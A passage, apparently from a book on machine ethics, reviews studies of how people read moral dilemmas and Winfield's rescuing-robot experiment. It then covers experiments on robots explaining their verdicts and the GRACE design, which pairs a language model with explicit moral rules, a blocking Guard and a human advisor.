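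The two versions in which the norm and the outcome agree might help, because do-no-harm never requires inaction when acting harms nobody. But participants' answers often seemed to make no sense. In Gawronski and colleagues' first study, 29% of answers favoured acting when both the norm and the outcome opposed it, and 32% opposed acting when both favoured it.

Baron and Goodwin suspected that the participants understood the stories differently from the researchers. They tested this on 100 people from a mostly American online panel, using two of the original stories and three new ones. They asked what the person in each story should do, which option had the better outcome, and whether a moral rule favoured either option.

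The table gives the percentage of answers that went against both the norm and the outcome. The researchers' columns are based on the norms and outcomes that the story writers intended, and the participants' columns are based on each person's answers to the extra questions.

| Story | Both favour inaction: researchers' view | Both favour inaction: participants' view | Both favour acting: researchers' view | Both favour acting: participants' view |
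|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia (new) | 6% | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Data (new) | 23% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Train (new) | 14% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Ransom (original) | 26% | 7% | 32% | 4% |
| Virus (original) | 26% | 7% | 40% | 9% |

Most of the puzzling answers make sense when analysed using the participants' own view of the story instead of the researchers'. In one version of the virus story, a student in quarantine will die unless she goes home for treatment, but moving her may spread a virus that causes severe stomach cramps. Gawronski and colleagues intended both the norm and the outcome to favour moving her, yet 40% of participants disagreed. When asked for comments, one participant suggested flying in specialists from the student's home country.

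If that were possible, it could save the student without spreading the virus, and it might dominate both options in the story. The participant was answering a different question from the one the researchers asked. Similarly, people who object to one of HERA's verdicts may accept the principle but be thinking of an option that the modeller left out.

In one version of the train story, an engineer sees a fallen tree on the tracks. Stopping will injure nobody, but if he does nothing, the train will hit the tree and injure some passengers. Only 4% of participants thought he should do nothing. If doing nothing is an inert option, do-no-harm permits it, while the Pareto principle requires him to stop. The answers suggest that few people would be satisfied with do-no-harm alone. However, the law in this version also requires the engineer to stop, so participants may have been thinking of the law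 rather than the passengers.

Baron and Goodwin also found that many participants saw no conflict in the versions meant to set norm against outcome, because they thought that the moral rule and the better outcome favoured the same option. In 94% of the 644 such answers, the participant recommended that option. Some people may have chosen first and then persuaded themselves that both the rule and the outcome supported their choice. Others may have misread the story and chosen accordingly. Either way, the verdict alone does not show which principle someone used. A participant who would leave the trolley's switch alone may reject utilitarian reasoning, or may think that leaving it alone has the better outcome.

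### A robot that rescued others

With a robot, the programmer decides which actions and outcomes count, so this kind of misunderstanding does not arise. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built an early example from small wheeled robots. Robot A, named after Asimov, had to cross an arena without entering a square that represented a hole. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

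Twice a second, a simulator tried out about 30 possible movements for A and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds. The program then gave each result a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Winfield and colleagues explain the idea with four movements:

| Movement | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
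| Ahead and to the right, towards the human | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a movement that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the movement least dangerous for the human. Here it must go right and risk a low-speed collision, because otherwise the human will fall into the hole.

HERA's do-no-harm principle would forbid going to the right, since the collision is a bad consequence that standing still avoids. A rule that counts net harm per person would permit it if damage to the robot does not count, because the human's danger falls from 10 to 4. If the Pareto principle compares how the robot and the human fare, it rules out only driving straight ahead, which is worse for the robot than standing still and no better for the human. If the robot's safety does not matter, going to the right dominates every other option.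 Winfield and colleagues' rule goes further than the ordinary Pareto principle because it gives human safety absolute priority over the robot's.

In the trials with one H, robot A succeeded every time. It drove into H's path, and H's obstacle avoidance turned H away from the hole. The researchers then added a second H, so A had two robots to rescue and little time. In 33 runs, A rescued one robot 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times, as Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

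A had enough time to save at least one of them. In the failed runs, it set off towards one robot, switched to the other almost immediately, and lost so much time changing course that it reached neither. The successes depended partly on luck, because tiny differences in starting positions and timing sometimes led the program to detect danger to one robot first, so A was already on its way there when the program detected danger to the other.

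Winfield explains that his team deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between the two, because they wanted a balanced dilemma and thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide such a rule. The two robots were in the same danger, so do-no-harm, the Pareto principle and the utilitarian principle would all accept either rescue. A only needed a rule that made it finish the rescue it had started. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this solution in his later robots, which choose at random in such cases and then stick to their choice.

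The experiment illustrates why a robot should evaluate whole plans. At each half-second step, heading for either robot was defensible. But the resulting path saved neither, and going straight to either one would have dominated it.

The experiment is less informative about how robots would behave around people. The researchers had programmed the arena's layout into the simulator, and an external tracking system supplied the positions of all the robots. Robot A therefore did not have to recognise a person or a hazard, which is probably the harder problem outside a laboratory. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that the robot is ethical in a sense that an ethicist would have to accept.

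### Robots that explain their verdicts

HERA's prototype IMMANUEL (Interactive Moral Machine based on Multiple Ethical Principles) was designed to discuss dilemmas with people. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) say they built it largely to understand how varied people's moral reasoning is in conversation with a robot.

Their idea of letting a robot hesitate and ask for people's opinions may lead people to blame the robot more. *Felix Lindner Publications* summarises a 2018 pilot study by Lindner and Hanna Stellmach. They showed 80 people a video of a robot that explained a moral dilemma and what it had decided to do. The robot sounded certain in some versions and expressed doubt in others. Participants who did not already know the dilemma seemed to blame the robot more for the same action when it expressed doubt. Doubt had less effect on how wrong they thought the action was, and no significant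 effect on their general impression of the robot.

A robot that honestly reports being 80% sure its action is permissible may therefore get more blame than one that hides its uncertainty. The study was small and tested reactions to a video, so it does not show how people would react to a robot that had just made a decision about them. It suggests that designers who want honest robots should explain to users why a robot might be unsure.

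Krarup and colleagues tested whether a robot's explanations help people predict its later verdicts. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, leaving out anyone who had finished in under three minutes or taken more than 30. Every participant read the trolley problem and a robot's verdict on it. Depending on the group, the robot justified its verdict by one of three principles:

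- **Deontological:** the man may pull the lever because pulling a lever is not bad in itself.
- **Utilitarian:** he may pull it because saving five lives is better than saving one.
- **Do-no-harm:** he may not pull it because his action would cause the one person's death.

For each principle, one group also read how the robot judged the other option. Everyone then predicted how the robot would judge the footbridge case. The researchers told them to set aside their own opinions.

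Participants thought the robot more likely to approve of the push if they had read the utilitarian explanation than if they had read either of the others. The comparison between the utilitarian and deontological groups is the most informative, because both groups had read that pulling the lever was permissible. Since their predictions still differed, they must have used the reasons and not just copied the verdict.

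The evidence for do-no-harm is weaker, because its verdict is the same in both cases. A participant could correctly predict that the robot would forbid the push by remembering that it had forbidden pulling the lever. The boat case would provide better evidence, because do-no-harm with the but-for test permits throwing the biggest person overboard. A participant who had learned only that "this robot never sacrifices one person for several" would predict the wrong verdict.

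The do-no-harm groups also thought it more likely than the utilitarian groups did that the robot would reject *both* options on the footbridge, although do-no-harm permits refraining. Some participants may not have realised that a rule against causing harm lets people stand by while harm happens. Telling them the robot's verdict on refraining in the trolley case should have corrected this. Those who had this information rated refraining higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and the longer explanations brought no significant benefit overall. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the contrast for themselves.

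The study did not include the Pareto principle. Participants also predicted verdicts without judging them, so the study shows that people can learn what a robot's principle is, but not that they would want a robot that follows it.

### Moral rules for language models

HERA needs someone to describe the actions and their consequences in advance, as did Winfield's robot. A language model has to respond to whatever a user writes, usually without such a description. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to add explicit moral rules to such systems.

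Jahn and colleagues start from the shortcomings of current training methods. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which works in practice but may fail to capture complicated values. Another method, Constitutional AI, gives the model written principles, but how the model applies them is hidden inside a neural network. Jahn and colleagues also discuss Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers. It predicted such judgments accurately but had systematic biases. A system trained to imitate people would presumably also pick up the preference for inaction that Baron studied, whether or not that preference is justified.

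In their view, these methods all combine two different questions, what would best achieve the task and what is morally acceptable. GRACE separates them by dividing the work into four roles:

- The *Moral Module* applies explicit rules to the situation and works out which types of action are permissible.
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the original AI system, which chooses the action that best serves its task within those limits.
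- The *Guard* checks the chosen action and blocks it if it is not of a permissible type.
- The *Moral Advisor*, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the system after a mistake by stating what it should have done and why.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapy assistant, though they stress that they do not endorse using AI for therapy before it is ready. The assistant starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient then writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive and they have not expressed any wish, so only the privacy rule applies, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger, so the Moral Module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

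The assistant's first response has the same fault as do-no-harm, since doing nothing breaks no rule even though someone may die. A duty to prevent harm corrects this but creates a new conflict in the next example, where the patient announces the same plan and asks the assistant not to intervene. The assistant should now both report the danger and respect the patient's wish, and neither rule has priority.

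The Asimovian principle can forbid every option when duties conflict. GRACE instead permits either action, much as the Pareto principle does when neither option dominates. The Decision-Making Module then chooses, and may take into account how serious the danger is, whether an intervention would succeed and how each action would affect the therapy. This is the least convincing part of the example, because whether to override the wishes of a patient in danger is a moral question, and GRACE leaves it to the module that Jahn and colleagues designed to pursue the task. The advisor could rank the two rules, but would have to foresee the conflict or wait until it happened.

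In GRACE, harm always counts as a reason against an action, but a stronger reason can override it. GRACE could therefore permit surgery, which the do-no-harm principle forbids. To make it follow do-no-harm, the advisor would have to rank the rule against causing harm above every other rule, and the Moral Module would still need a way to determine what counts as causing harm.

The Guard's checks are difficult because one action can have several descriptions. Jahn and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same movement is moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Similarly, a rule might require the assistant to report a danger, but the assistant does this by dialling a number or producing text. In the assistant example, the Guard can block a call if the number does not belong to an emergency service. Checking whether a paragraph of advice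 respects a patient's wishes or will lead to harm would be much harder. When the effects are uncertain, the Guard may only be able to estimate the probability that an action is of a permissible type, and someone then has to decide how high that probability must be.

Jahn and colleagues report two small implementations that show the approach is feasible, one with a language model and one with a system that learns by trial and error. They are still developing the full version and plan to measure how much the moral rules reduce performance, how reliably the system follows them in new situations, and how well it can use advice from real people. They wrote the therapy example to explain the design, so it is not evidence that a language model would behave this way with a real patient.
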